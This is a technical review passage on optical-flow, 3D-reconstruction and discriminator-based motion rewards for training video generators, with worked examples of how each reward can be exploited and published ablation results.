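The ablation includes a direct test of shake, in which each jittered frame was shifted by up to 6 pixels in each direction and rotated by up to 2 degrees. The rotation of neighbouring frames then differs by 1.3 degrees on average, which moves the corners of a 480 × 854 picture by about 11 pixels. That alone would earn roughly the full reward under Choi and colleagues' flow formula. A judge trained without jitter pairs scored the original above the jittered version only 53% of the time. It received the frame differences and detected held frames perfectly, so it could evidently detect movement without recognising which movement was fake.

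When its training included jitter pairs, the judge rejected every jittered clip in the test. But the test clips had the same kind of jitter as the training clips, so this is weaker evidence than the 77% on swapped flow, which was not in its training. Li and colleagues didn't test VideoAlign or VideoScore on jitter. Their fine-tuning experiments measured how much the videos moved, but didn't check for new kinds of false movement.

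Their attacks include neither flicker nor excessive speed. Flicker could fool the motion-aware judge because a patch of leaves redrawn in every frame produces large frame differences, just as leaves in the wind do. The jitter pairs move the whole picture, so the judge may not learn from them to recognize a local change of texture. Excessive speed is hard for any judge to detect if it receives only a few frames per second. A person gliding at twice walking pace looks normal in each frame, so the judge would have to relate the length of the steps to the distance covered.

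Better labels might make learned judges harder to fool. In its final evaluation of LongCat-Video, the Meituan team treated both prolonged stillness and excessive jitter as faults of motion quality. A motion head trained on pairs labelled that way might learn to penalise both, but the team doesn't describe the labels for its reward model in that detail.

A slow camera drift is probably the easiest way to get a high score from both a flow reward and a learned judge. UnifiedReward-Flex penalized the camera pan in the kettle clip because the prompt asked for a still camera. But most prompts don't mention the camera, so a judge has to assess from the scene alone whether the movement fits.

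## Can an optical-flow reward be repaired?

An optical-flow reward can be partly repaired. Developers have added terms that discount camera movement, limit speed and penalise jerky or distorted motion, and most of these terms are effective against the exploit they target. But the repaired rewards still score some empty movement too high and some real action too low, and the penalties for rough motion tend to favour videos that move less. Three designs from 2026 illustrate this: a modified flow score, a reward based on 3D reconstruction, and the motion part of a reward for emotional video.

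### A window for foreground movement

For SkyReels, Choi and colleagues replaced their capped average with a score that subtracts the typical movement of the picture. The program uses the same eight frame pairs as before. For each pair it takes the top-5% flow $m_k$ and subtracts $\tilde m_k$, the median flow length over the whole frame, then averages the differences:

$$m_{\text{fg}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}(m_k - \tilde m_k)$$

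The reward depends on where this average falls:

$$R = \mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{fg}}-3}{5-3}\right)\cdot\mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{8-m_{\text{fg}}}{8-5}\right)$$

Here clamp limits values to between 0 and 1. The reward is zero up to 3 pixels, rises to 1 at 5 pixels, and falls back to zero at 8.

Subtracting the median is meant to keep camera movement from earning reward. When the whole picture slides sideways, the median pixel moves as far as the fastest ones, so the difference is zero. The upper limit is there to discourage excessive speed. Choi and colleagues say they chose a bounded window so that more flow would not keep raising the reward. The earlier cap already did that, but the window also reduces the reward for fast clips.

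The author calculated the effect of the change on the five invented clips from earlier sections, assuming perfect flow except for the deliberate error in clip C.

| Clip (400 × 640) | Top-5% flow minus median | Windowed reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: walking person | 4.8 | 0.90 |
| B: shaken photograph | 0 | 0 |
| C: flicker mistaken for 5 pixels | 5 | 1.00 |
| C: flicker mistaken for 10 pixels | 10 | 0 |
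| D: photograph zoomed in and out | about 4.9 | about 0.97 |
| E: person at 20 pixels per frame | 12 | 0 |

The walker now scores well, and the shaken photograph, which got the maximum score under the capped average, scores zero. A steady pan, the most plausible-looking exploit of the earlier formula, also scores zero. But the flickering patch and the pulsing zoom both score higher than the walker.

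### Exploits that still score

In a zoom, the median pixel moves less than the corners. In clip D the corners move about 12 pixels and the median pixel about 7, and the difference is almost exactly at the peak of the window. Rolling the photograph by 2 degrees in one frame and back in the next gives the same result, because rotation also moves the corners most. Slow camera work is less of a problem, because a steady zoom earns no reward unless it enlarges the picture by more than about 2.1% per frame, which would nearly triple its size over the 53 frames.

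Sideways camera movement is harder to exclude because near objects shift more than distant ones. If a fence post fills 5% of the frame and shifts 5 pixels more than the landscape behind it, the video gets the full reward even though nothing in the scene moves.

Jitter that affects only a patch is also still rewarded. If a patch covering 5% of an otherwise still frame is randomly offset from its original position in every frame, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 pixels along each axis, the patch moves 5 pixels per frame on average and the video scores 1.

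The new formula also lets a clip earn a high reward from a single hard cut, a loophole the old one had nearly closed. The capped average limited each frame pair separately, whereas the windowed version averages before capping. Suppose a clip is completely still except for a hard cut within one of the eight pairs, and the flow network estimates that the fastest pixels in that pair move 40 pixels more than the median. The average is then 40 / 8 = 5 pixels, and the clip gets the full reward.

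### Real movement that scores nothing

The formula gives zero to clip E, where the running figure glides too fast for its gait, but it would also give zero to a real runner. For a figure of that size (160 pixels tall, covering 3% of the frame), the reward falls to zero at 13.3 pixels per frame, or about 2.1 metres per second, which is a slow jog.

Smaller figures have the opposite problem. A person who covers 1% of the frame earns nothing below about 4 metres per second and has to run at nearly 7 to get the full reward. The window is fixed in pixels, so it suits walkers at only one distance from the camera. It also doesn't scale with resolution. At twice the width and height, Clip A has a top-5% flow of 9.6 and would score 0 instead of 0.90.

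Subtracting the median also removes some legitimate movement. If the camera follows the walker in clip A, she stays in the middle of the picture while the background slides past at 8 pixels per frame. The fastest pixels and the median pixel are then both in the background, so the reward is zero. The same happens in a close-up where a galloping horse fills more than half the frame, because the median pixel is on the horse.

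There is little evidence on how much these weaknesses matter in training. Choi and colleagues never tried both formulas on the same generator. They do report that SkyReels' camera-motion score on VBench hardly changed with training (31.32 before, 30.93 after). This suggests that discounting camera movement did little damage to it, but the two other algorithms trained on the same rewards ended at similar scores.

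### Estimating the camera's movement

A program can estimate the camera's movement at every pixel instead of subtracting one number. *Future Optical Flow Prediction Improves Robot Control & Video Generation* (2026) does this by fitting a homography to the flow. Its algorithm samples the flow at every eighth pixel in each direction and fits the homography with RANSAC, which looks for the transformation that fits the most sampled points and ignores the rest. It then calculates the flow that this transformation would cause at each pixel, compensates for it, and applies a small noise threshold to what remains.

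This correction would remove the flow of clip D, because a homography can represent zooming and rolling. It would also restore the reward for the walker whom the camera follows. The background's 8 pixels would count as camera movement, and subtracting them as vectors would leave the walker with her own 8 pixels. The correction would not help against flicker or a trembling patch. The fence post would still stand out, because a homography can't represent differences in depth. The runner would still score zero, because the speed limit is a separate part of the formula.

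### Measuring motion in three dimensions

*Stream4D* avoids the depth problem by basing its reward on a reconstruction of the scene. For each generated clip, one network estimates the camera's position in 26 frames, and a second network, MoVieS, turns those frames into a cloud of small coloured blobs that can move over time. The program then renders the cloud from the estimated camera positions, and the clip earns the reconstruction reward if the rendered frames closely match the originals.

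The motion reward offsets the slight advantage that calmer clips have in reconstruction. Across test prompts, reconstruction quality and the amount of motion had a rank correlation of −0.27. Let $v$ be the displacement in 3D space, from one sampled frame to the next, of the point visible at a pixel. Let $m$ be the average length of $v$ over the fastest 20% of all pixels and times in the clip, weighted by how confident MoVieS is in each. The reward is a product:

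$$R_{\text{mot}} = \underbrace{e^{-(m-m_{\text{nat}})^2/2\sigma^2}}_{\text{gate}}\cdot\underbrace{e^{-\overline{\lVert v_{t+1}-v_t\rVert}/(m+c)}}_{\text{smoothness}}\cdot\underbrace{e^{-200\left(\overline{\lVert\nabla_x v\rVert}+\overline{\lVert\nabla_y v\rVert}\right)}}_{\text{rigidity}}$$

The bars denote averages over the same fast pixels, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

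- The gate is meant to block freezing and excessive speed. It peaks when $m$ equals $m_{\text{nat}} = 0.020$, the median motion of the untrained model's clips, and $\sigma$ is 0.010. (The units are those of the reconstructed scene.) A frozen clip gets a gate value of 0.14, and so does a clip with twice the target motion.
- Smoothness is meant to block jitter. It falls when points change velocity sharply between frames.
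- Rigidity is meant to block tearing and melting. It falls when neighbouring pixels move at very different 3D velocities.

If the camera estimate is right, camera movement should not appear as movement of the points, so the shaken photograph and the pulsing zoom should score no better than a frozen clip. The smoothness factor penalizes a patch that jumps back and forth. If the patch moves at the target speed, its velocity changes by twice that speed at every step, and smoothness is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, so the patch scores no more than a still photograph.

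The effect on flicker is less certain, because it depends on how MoVieS reconstructs a texture that changes in every frame. The reward samples only 26 frames from clips of 81 or 165, so it can miss a brief fault between samples. It is also slow, because the reconstruction takes about 7 seconds per clip.

The final reward is the sum of the reconstruction score, the motion reward and HPSv2, an image-preference score. The program rescales each by its average and spread within a batch so that none dominates because of its units.

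### What the gate and the quality factors changed

The ablations in *Stream4D* varied the motion reward on three generators: Self-Forcing and Causal-Forcing, which make clips of about 5 seconds, and LongLive, which made clips of 10.3 seconds. Gemini-3.5-Flash, a vision-language model, compared each trained model's clips with those of its untrained version. It was not given the reward or the method names, and it compared every pair in both orders. Its motion score is 1 if the trained clip keeps the untrained clip's motion, 0.5 if motion is reduced and 0 if motion is mostly lost. Its consistency score is the percentage of prompts on which the trained clip keeps the motion and holds its objects together better. Ties count half, and a frozen clip always loses.

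| Motion reward | Motion: Self-Forcing | Motion: Causal-Forcing | Motion: LongLive | Consistency: Self-Forcing | Consistency: Causal-Forcing | Consistency: LongLive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate × smoothness × rigidity | 0.833 | 0.765 | 0.706 | 82.2 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| $m$ × smoothness × rigidity | 0.923 | 0.578 | 0.884 | 71.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 |
| Gate alone | 0.795 | 0.619 | 0.978 | 75.8 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
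| Smoothness × rigidity | 0.406 | 0.396 | 0.699 | 36.4 | 31.2 | 74.1 |
| Gate + smoothness + rigidity | 0.750 | 0.525 | 0.995 | 75.9 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
| None | 0.341 | 0.453 | 0.416 | 31.1 | 22.4 | 44.6 |

The linear term in the second row multiplies the quality factors by $m$ itself, so faster clips get a higher reward as long as their quality holds. On Self-Forcing and LongLive, it kept more motion than the Gaussian gate in the first row but made the videos worse. VideoAlign's motion head scored the trained model's clip higher than the untrained model's on 47.4% of prompts for Self-Forcing and 56.8% for LongLive, compared with 62.8% and 79.0% under the gate. Reconstruction quality fell too. The two quality factors therefore did not prevent the linear reward from increasing the amount of motion while making that motion worse.

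On Causal-Forcing, however, the linear term kept less motion than the gate did and produced lower consistency. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and every variant appears to be a single training run, so some of these gaps may be noise.

Removing the gate left two factors that a still video maximises, and Self-Forcing and Causal-Forcing lost much of their motion. LongLive's results were almost the same with or without the gate. The quality factors mattered most on LongLive, where using the gate alone kept nearly all the motion but lowered VideoAlign's overall preference from 84.4% to 50.2%. Adding the three factors instead of multiplying them lets high scores on some make up for a poor score on another. On LongLive, adding them kept almost all the motion, but the judge preferred the untrained model on most prompts.

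VideoAlign would not have detected the loss of motion on Self-Forcing. It scored the variant without a gate above the untrained model on 74.6% of prompts, compared with 66.2% for the complete reward, even though the judge found that the variant had reduced or lost most of the motion.

### Results and cross-checks

With the complete reward, all three generators produced clips that were easier to reconstruct. *Stream4D* measures this with PSNR, a score in decibels that rises as the rendered frames get closer to the originals. Because the reconstruction model, MoVieS, also supplied the training reward, *Stream4D* repeats the measurement with 4DGT, which has a different architecture and training data.

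| Generator | PSNR with MoVieS, before and after | PSNR with 4DGT, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Forcing | 16.88 → 20.34 | 16.28 → 17.24 |
| Causal-Forcing | 15.44 → 20.97 | 15.03 → 17.21 |
| LongLive | 17.44 → 24.20 | 15.45 → 20.03 |

The gains persisted but shrank, from 3.5 to 1.0 decibels on Self-Forcing and from 6.8 to 4.6 on LongLive. Part of the improvement was therefore specific to the reconstructor used in training. Both reconstructors rely on the same camera estimator, as the paper acknowledges, so an error in that estimator could raise both scores.

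A second reconstructor doesn't protect against freezing either, because a still scene is easy for any reconstructor. On 500 randomly chosen prompts, VideoGPA, whose reward is based on rigid 3D scenes, had the highest PSNR on Self-Forcing under both reconstructors. But its motion score was only 0.477, and the judge preferred it to the untrained model on 38.3% of prompts. (*Stream4D* used its own reproductions of VideoGPA and a similar method, World-R1, because neither had published versions for generators that make video piece by piece.) On the same prompts, only the complete reward beat the untrained model on all three generators in the judge's consistency comparison.

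The judge is therefore the more important check, and its instructions cover several known exploits. They tell it not to count flickering texture or camera pans over a frozen scene as motion. Its main weakness is that it gets only five frames per second from 16-frame-per-second videos, so it could easily miss rapid jitter or flicker.

Five people also compared LongLive clips for 50 prompts, with one person rating each pair. They preferred the trained model's motion to World-R1's in 72% of pairs and to VideoGPA's in 87%. They preferred the trained model's motion to the untrained model's in only 43% of pairs, but preferred its videos overall in 60%. With 50 pairs, neither the 43% nor the 60% differs clearly from an even split. The judge preferred the trained model's motion to the untrained model's 63% of the time. A caption in the paper states that the judge agreed with people in putting this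 figure below 50%, which contradicts the table beneath it.

The human study supports the claim that the method avoids the freezing caused by rigid-scene rewards, but it doesn't show that training made movement look more natural than in the untrained model.

### A target taken from the model itself

The gate treats the untrained model's median motion as natural, which works only if that model's clips already move about as much as they should. If they contain half the motion that the prompts call for, a clip with the right amount has twice the median and gets a gate value of 0.14, the same as a frozen clip. The frozen clip then gets the higher reward because it scores 1 on both quality factors.

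An experiment on Self-Forcing shows how strongly the target controls the outcome.

| Gate target | Motion score | Consistency | PSNR with MoVieS | VideoAlign preference, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.522 | 44.7 | 21.10 | 63.8 |
| 0.020 | 0.833 | 82.2 | 20.34 | 66.2 |
| 0.030 | 0.916 | 74.4 | 18.87 | 53.2 |

The amount of motion rose and fell with the target. A developer whose generator produces too little motion could therefore raise the target or take it from real footage, though the paper didn't test the second option. But the higher target lowered the other three scores, so raising it may not help a generator that draws fast movement badly. The motion score is also capped at 1, so it can't show whether a model produces more motion than its untrained version.

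The gate also has one target for every prompt, so it treats the same amount of movement as ideal for falling coffee beans and a roller skater. The window that Choi and colleagues use has this limitation too. Staying near the starting level of motion is less of a drawback in video editing, because the source clip shows how much movement to expect. When the motion-aware judge from Li and colleagues replaced the composite reward for editing, motion stayed near its initial level, which is usually what an editor wants.

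### A target that depends on the prompt

*EmoReward* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets the amount of movement separately for each prompt. It trains video generators to express emotions, and a planning step gives each prompt a target arousal (emotional intensity) $a^*$ between 0 and 1. Motion naturalness is one of seven cues in its emotion reward.

The program shrinks the frames to 160 pixels on the shorter side and estimates optical flow. It then calculates four quality scores, each of the form $e^{-x/\sigma}$, where $x$ is an average error and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls.

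| Score | What the error $x$ measures | Exploit it works against | $\sigma$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth flow | Change in average flow length between frames | Sudden bursts | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Camera jerk | Abrupt change in the average flow vector | Camera shake | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Warp error | Mismatch after moving the previous frame along the flow | Deformation and redrawn texture | 0.085 | 0.24 |
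| Flicker | Mismatch after shifting the whole previous frame by the average flow | Flickering | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The weighted sum is $r_{\text{base}}$. The activity level is $E = 1 - e^{-\bar m/1.5}$, where $\bar m$ is the average flow length over the clip, and the motion score is

$$s = 0.82\,r_{\text{base}} + 0.18\,(1-\lvert E-a^*\rvert)$$

The author calculated the score of four simple clips with a target of 0.5, assuming perfect flow between adjacent frames.

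| Clip | Motion score |
|---|---|
| Still photograph | 0.91 |
| A: walking person | about 0.92 |
| B: shaken photograph | 0.73 |
| Photograph with a steady pan of 2.5 pixels per frame | nearly 1.00 |

The camera-jerk score detects the shaken photograph, because the average flow vector reverses in every frame. It misses a pulsing zoom, because movements to the left and right cancel out in the average vector. It also misses the steady pan, which has no jerk. The pan's flow covers the whole frame, so it reaches the target activity almost exactly. The walker, who covers 3% of the frame, gets an activity level of only 0.06. VBench averages the fastest 5% of pixels to avoid this problem.

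The published tests evaluate the whole emotion reward, so they don't show what the motion score contributed. Under SAGE-GRPO, one of the three training algorithms, adding the emotion reward raised VideoAlign's motion quality from −0.33 to −0.09. Under DanceGRPO, motion quality stayed at about −0.38. In a study with 18 participants and 30 prompts, people rated the temporal coherence of the SAGE-GRPO videos as good in 54.3% of judgments with the emotion reward and 51.5% without it, and as bad in 20.2% with it and 28.9% without it. The main comparison includes no measure of how much the videos moved.

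Zheng and colleagues also adjust each cue's weight based on how well it agreed with VideoAlign in an earlier run. The weight on motion naturalness rose by a factor of 1.51, the second-largest increase. This is weak evidence that the score detects good movement, because VideoAlign's motion head has rated frozen clips above moving ones, and both scores may be higher for calm videos.

### Do the quality terms favour stillness?

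A clip without movement has no jitter, jerk or warping, so it gets the highest possible score on every quality term in both rewards. A term for the amount of motion has to outweigh that advantage, and the two rewards give this term different weights.

In the score from Zheng and colleagues, a frozen clip gets at least 0.82 whatever the target, and the activity term can add at most 0.18 to a moving clip's score. With a target of 0.5, a clip with exactly the right activity scores higher than a frozen one only if its quality score stays above about 0.89. Small errors can use up almost all of that margin. If the average flow length changes by 0.05 pixels per frame, the camera jerk is 0.05 pixels, and both mismatches are 1% of the brightness range, the quality score is 0.895. The moving clip then scores 0.914 and the frozen clip 0.910. The program reduces the weight of the motion score by up to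 18% when the flow hardly varies, but that doesn't change which clip scores higher.

In *Stream4D*, the pull toward less motion is much weaker because the gate multiplies the other factors and drops to 0.14 for a frozen clip. The smoothness factor divides by the clip's own speed, so playing the same movement twice as fast does not change it. The rigidity factor has no such correction. Doubling the speed doubles the flow differences between neighbouring pixels, so a rigidity of 0.8 falls to 0.64. If rigidity is 0.8 at the gate's target motion of 0.020, the product of the gate and rigidity peaks at 0.0189, only 6% lower.

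## Does comparing motion with real or simulated motion avoid the problem?

Comparing a clip with correct motion removes the incentive to keep adding movement, because the clip that matches best gets the highest score. But reward hacking is still possible. Several of the rewards below give a motionless clip full or nearly full marks, and a network trained to recognise real motion was fooled within a few rounds of training. Some methods compare the clip with a single correct clip, and others with a law of physics, a simulated human body, or a collection of real footage.

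### A reference clip of a falling object

Li, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *PISA Experiments*, gave a generator a picture of an object hanging in mid-air and asked for a video of its fall. (This is a different team from the one that built the motion-aware judge.) They first fine-tuned Open-Sora, an open video generator, on 5,000 two-second clips from a physics simulator. They then trained it by backpropagation against a reward. The simulator provides the correct clip for every starting picture, so RAFT can estimate the flow of both clips:

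$$R = -\,\lvert V_{\text{gen}} - V_{\text{ref}}\rvert$$

The maximum is zero, and a clip reaches it only by having the same flow as the reference at every pixel.

An invented example shows the benefit of this comparison and a remaining problem. In the reference, an object that covers 2% of the frame falls 10 pixels between two frames in front of a still background. Each generated clip's score is minus the average difference in motion over the frame. A photograph that jumps 10 pixels sideways is wrong almost everywhere and gets about −10. A motionless photograph is wrong only on the object and gets −0.2. If the object falls at the right speed but lags so far behind that it no longer overlaps the reference, the clip is wrong both where the object is and where it should be, and gets −0.4. A fall in slightly the wrong place can therefore score worse than no fall. Fine-tuning first probably helps,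 since a model that already drops objects roughly correctly will overlap the reference more often.

*PhysRVG* (2026) avoids this penalty by comparing the position of the object's centre in each frame, which suits rigid objects. If the reference object has fallen 300 pixels, a generated object that has fallen 200 has an error of 100, and one that never moved has an error of 300. The reward is the negative of a weighted average of these errors, and a second component detects collisions.

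In the PISA tests, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The table gives the average distance between the centres of the generated and true objects (lower is better) and the overlap of their outlines (higher is better).

| Open-Sora version | Centre error, real videos | Overlap, real videos | Centre error, simulated videos of new objects | Overlap, simulated videos of new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
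| Untrained | 0.175 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| Fine-tuned, then flow reward | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuned, then outline reward | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.032 | 0.145 |

The flow reward brought objects closer to their true positions but nearly halved the overlap for new objects. A reward that compared outlines had the opposite effect on those objects. So even a reward based on ground truth improved the property it measured at the expense of another.

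The method also requires a still camera, an object that starts at rest, and no force other than gravity acting on it during the fall. When Li, Michel and colleagues tested drops from heights and distances outside the training range, the average error in the time of impact rose from 0.091 to 0.187 seconds.

Comparing with a single reference also counts only one outcome as correct when many would be. A picture doesn't show whether an object is small and near or large and far away, and the two would take different times to land. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on such ambiguous scenes and generated 128 clips from each of 50 pictures. The falls they examined were consistent with gravity at some plausible distance, but the spread of landing times was wrong for all 50 pictures. A text prompt for a roller skater allows far more correct videos, and no simulator provides a reference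 to compare them with.

### Testing flow against Newton's laws

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, test the motion against a physical law. An object that falls, flies or slides under constant forces has constant acceleration, so its flow changes by the same amount from one frame pair to the next. Their penalty measures any departure from this:

$$\lVert \phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

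where $\phi_t$ is the flow between frames $t$ and $t+1$. If an object moves 4, 6 and 8 pixels in successive pairs, the result is 8 − 12 + 4 = 0. If it moves 4, 6 and 11 pixels, the result is 3 and the penalty is 9.

The formula doesn't constrain the size of the acceleration, so zero acceleration satisfies it. A still photograph passes, and so does a steady pan across one. A worse solution is for the falling object to vanish, leaving nothing to move. Le and colleagues list this among the kinds of reward hacking that their full method reduces.

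An object that vanishes can even score better than one that falls perfectly, because an empty scene has no error. The formula, as written, compares the flow at a fixed pixel, and that flow jumps when the object arrives and again when it leaves. The author calculated the error for an object 72 pixels tall that moves steadily downwards at 10 pixels per frame. Although the motion is flawless, four strips, each 10 pixels deep, have an error of 10 pixels, and their combined area is more than half the object's.

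To block these solutions, the method adds a "mass conservation" reward. V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video network, converts the generated clip and a simulated clip of the same scene into numerical features. The penalty grows with the difference between the two sets of features, so a missing object raises it. The reward measures appearance rather than mass. It also brings back the need for a reference clip, so every training scene must have a simulated counterpart.

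Le and colleagues report better results than PISA's approach on five kinds of motion: free fall, horizontal throws, parabolic throws, and sliding up or down a ramp. The improvement held for heights, speeds and amounts of friction outside the training range, but all the clips have a fixed side-on camera and a static background. Few ordinary scenes fit the law. A ball breaks it when it bounces, and a walker's legs break it by speeding up and slowing down with every step.

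### Putting a human body in a physics simulator

*PhyMotion* (2026) covers walking, dancing and sport. A network recovers the person's three-dimensional pose from each frame, and a program transfers the motion to a humanoid in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The reward is the average of three scores, each between 0 and 1.

| Score | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Kinematic | Joints that rotate too fast or bend too far, and body parts that pass through each other |
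| Contact | Feet that slide, float or sink into the floor, and a centre of mass that isn't above the feet |
| Dynamic | Ground forces or joint torques beyond human limits, and high total effort |

The dynamic score, for example, falls when the vertical force on the ground exceeds three times body weight. The effort part falls steadily as the joints do more work, so a vigorous dance scores lower on it than a gentle one even if both are realistic.

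Every item in the table is a fault, and a person who stands still commits almost none of them. The author estimated from the published formulas that such a clip would earn a reward close to 1 if the floating check works as the main text describes, and about 0.9 under the appendix's version, which flags a completely motionless body. Before training, clips from the study's two generators, Causal Forcing and FastWan, averaged 0.871 and 0.853, so either generator could have raised its reward by making people stand still.

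Both generators did move less after training, even though the method penalises departures from the original model.

| | Causal Forcing, before and after | FastWan, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.871 → 0.902 | 0.853 → 0.913 |
| Dynamic Degree | 63.1 → 41.1 | 92.8 → 42.0 |
| VideoAlign motion quality | 1.241 → 1.313 | 1.307 → 1.318 |

Some of the lost flow probably came from artefacts. In 1,200 pairs of clips from six generators, Dynamic Degree correlated at −0.135 with people's judgements of the movement, so raters slightly preferred the clips with less flow. Three raters judged the pace of 250 clips from Causal Forcing before training and 250 after, and the share they found too fast or jittery fell from 10% to 4%. Gemini judged that 13.9% of the model's clips fully carried out the requested action before training and 21.5% did after.

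Some real movement was also lost. The share of clips that raters found too slow rose from 3% to 8%. *PhyMotion* shows examples in which the person barely moves or performs a simpler version of a difficult action, and calls this reward hacking. The pace and action tests were run only on Causal Forcing, although FastWan's Dynamic Degree fell more than twice as much.

In a separate study, people compared 1,487 pairs of clips on body structure, balance and naturalness. Training raised the Causal Forcing model's Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, by 68 points, equivalent to beating the untrained model about 60% of the time. None of the three criteria covered how much the person moved or whether the action was completed.

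The reward also depends on an accurate reconstruction. The body model always has two arms and two legs, so the network may turn a figure with three arms into a normal one. In a test with 50 badly distorted clips and 50 clean ones, the reward ranked a clean clip above a distorted one about 91% of the time. That test used existing generators, but training may produce distortions that the reconstruction hides. A wobbling wall or a flickering tree behind the person doesn't affect the score.

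Real movement can also lose points. The simulator assumes a flat floor, and six recordings of real people climbing stairs averaged only 0.75 on the contact score. When the developers added the stairs to the simulation, the average rose to 0.90.

### Learning what real motion looks like

*SHIFT* trains networks to tell real videos from generated ones by their motion, and rewards the generator for clips that the networks classify as real. It needs neither a reference clip nor a physical law that fits the scene.

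Its instantaneous reward begins with the continuity equation from fluid dynamics. With $I$ as the brightness at a pixel and $\mathbf{u}$ as the velocity of the picture there, the equation gives

$$S = \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla I + I\,(\nabla\cdot\mathbf{u})$$

The first term is the change in brightness at a fixed pixel. The second is the change due to a pattern moving past that pixel. The third accounts for thinning as the flow spreads out. A gas gets thinner when it expands, but an object doesn't get darker when the camera zooms in, so *SHIFT* drops the third term. What remains is the residual

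$$\delta = \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla I$$

Suppose brightness increases by 10 levels per pixel from left to right, and the pattern moves 3 pixels to the right. A fixed pixel gets 30 levels darker, the second term adds 30, and $\delta$ is 0. If the generator also redraws the pattern 5 levels brighter, $\delta$ is 5. The residual therefore measures brightness changes that movement doesn't explain, including flicker.

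In *SHIFT*, training the generator to make $\delta$ small produced blurry, static videos. A still clip has $\delta = 0$ everywhere, and blur reduces the brightness differences that produce a residual. Real footage has a nonzero residual because of changing light and sensor noise. *SHIFT* therefore feeds a map of $\delta$ and a map of the confidence in the flow estimate to a vision transformer, a type of image network. The network learns how the residuals of real clips differ from those of generated clips. It doesn't receive the flow itself, so the reward isn't a direct measure of how much the video moves.

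The long-term reward uses a second network. CoTracker3, a point-tracking model, follows 1,024 randomly chosen points from the first frame through the clip. For each point, the network receives the frame-to-frame displacement, the visibility, the tracker's confidence, and data on how the point's surroundings match over time. Choosing new points at random makes it harder for a generator to tailor its motion to them.

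Each network outputs the log-odds that a clip is real, and this number, limited to a fixed range, is the reward. A clip with a 50% probability of being real gets 0, and one with a 10% probability gets about −2.2. The generator's loss has two parts:

$$\tilde A\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t)-\tilde\epsilon\rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2$$

The first part is reward-weighted regression on a generated clip $\tilde x$, where $\tilde A$ is how much the clip's reward exceeds the average. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on a real clip $x$.

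*SHIFT* generates a batch of clips, and on each pass through the batch it updates the reward networks to separate those clips from real ones, then updates the generator. Clips that use a trick to raise the reward in one round therefore become examples of fake motion in the next. Generative adversarial networks also train a generator against a discriminator, but they pass the discriminator's gradient to the generator. *SHIFT* passes only the score, which gives the generator less information about the reward's weak points.

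### What the comparison with real footage achieved

*SHIFT* was tested on Stable Video Diffusion, a model that animates a picture, using about 4,000 short real clips. VBench's motion score averages Dynamic Degree, motion smoothness and temporal flickering. A separate measure, called Motion Score, tracks how much the videos move.

| Stable Video Diffusion | VBench appearance | VBench motion | Motion Score | Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) |
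|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.68 | 85.89 | 4.39 | 395.87 |
| Fine-tuned on real clips | 85.07 | 76.09 | 2.69 | 322.81 |
| *SHIFT* | 83.69 | 86.70 | 4.40 | 396.45 |

Even with real footage as training data, ordinary fine-tuning cut Dynamic Degree from 67 to 33. *SHIFT* prevented this loss. On Wan2.2-5B, a larger model, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Motion Score from 2.96 to 1.94, while *SHIFT* lowered it only to 2.93.

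These results are good evidence that the reward can keep a model's motion at its starting level, but weak evidence that it can improve on that level. If smoothness and flickering stayed the same, the gain of 0.81 in VBench motion amounts to about 2.4 points of Dynamic Degree. The reward also cancelled the gains that fine-tuning made in appearance and Fréchet Video Distance. The developers consider the lower distance after fine-tuning misleading, because that measure is biased towards the look of individual frames.

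### Freezing the reward networks

The evidence for refreshing the reward comes from a run in which the developers kept the two reward networks fixed. After seven epochs, the model trained on fixed networks had an overall VBench score of 84.76, and the model trained on refreshed networks had 84.75. By the ninth epoch, the fixed-network model's score had fallen to 81.90, while its reward had climbed from −5.15 to −2.22. The refreshed-network model's score stayed between 84.6 and 84.8.

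This is reward hacking observed during training, with a reward built from optical flow and point tracks. The refreshed reward stayed nearly level, but that is weak evidence on its own because the networks kept learning to recognise the latest clips. The stable VBench score is better evidence. The comparison covers only a few epochs, and the published scores don't show how the first model exploited the reward.

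Besides refreshing, limiting the reward's influence was a safeguard, because too strong a reward for realistic motion made motion worse on VBench. In a test with the instantaneous reward alone and fixed networks, the developers raised the reward's influence to 100 times the default. After the fifth epoch, VBench's appearance score fell from 83.39 to 81.25 and its motion score from 88.09 to 83.14.

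The choice of network also mattered. With no other safeguards, replacing the transformer in the instantaneous reward with a smaller convolutional network, ResNet-34, raised VBench motion to 94.72. Dynamic Degree must have been at least 84, because the other two components can't exceed 100. But appearance fell to 77.27 and Fréchet Video Distance rose to 636. The developers blame texture artefacts, which the convolutional network tends not to penalise because it evaluates small regions of the picture. They published no separate measurement of texture, and the transformer also had four times as many parameters. This is still the closest published case to the texture exploit described earlier. A developer who looked only at VBench's motion score would have chosen this model.

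### Real footage as a standard

A discriminator rewards whatever separates real clips from generated ones, including properties that nobody wants. Real footage contains hand-held shake, pans and sudden jolts. If a generator's videos are steadier than its training footage, the discriminator may score tracks from a shaking camera as more real than tracks from a still one, and the reward will then favour shake. Refreshing the networks wouldn't correct this, because the real clips would still contain the shake. No one has published a test for this effect. A developer could reduce the risk by using real footage shot on a tripod, but the reward would then penalise legitimate camera work.

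The reward networks in *SHIFT* don't receive the prompt, so their scores can't reflect whether a clip shows the requested action. If the prompt asks for a cartwheel, a clip of someone naturally shifting their weight could score as well as a clip of someone doing the cartwheel.

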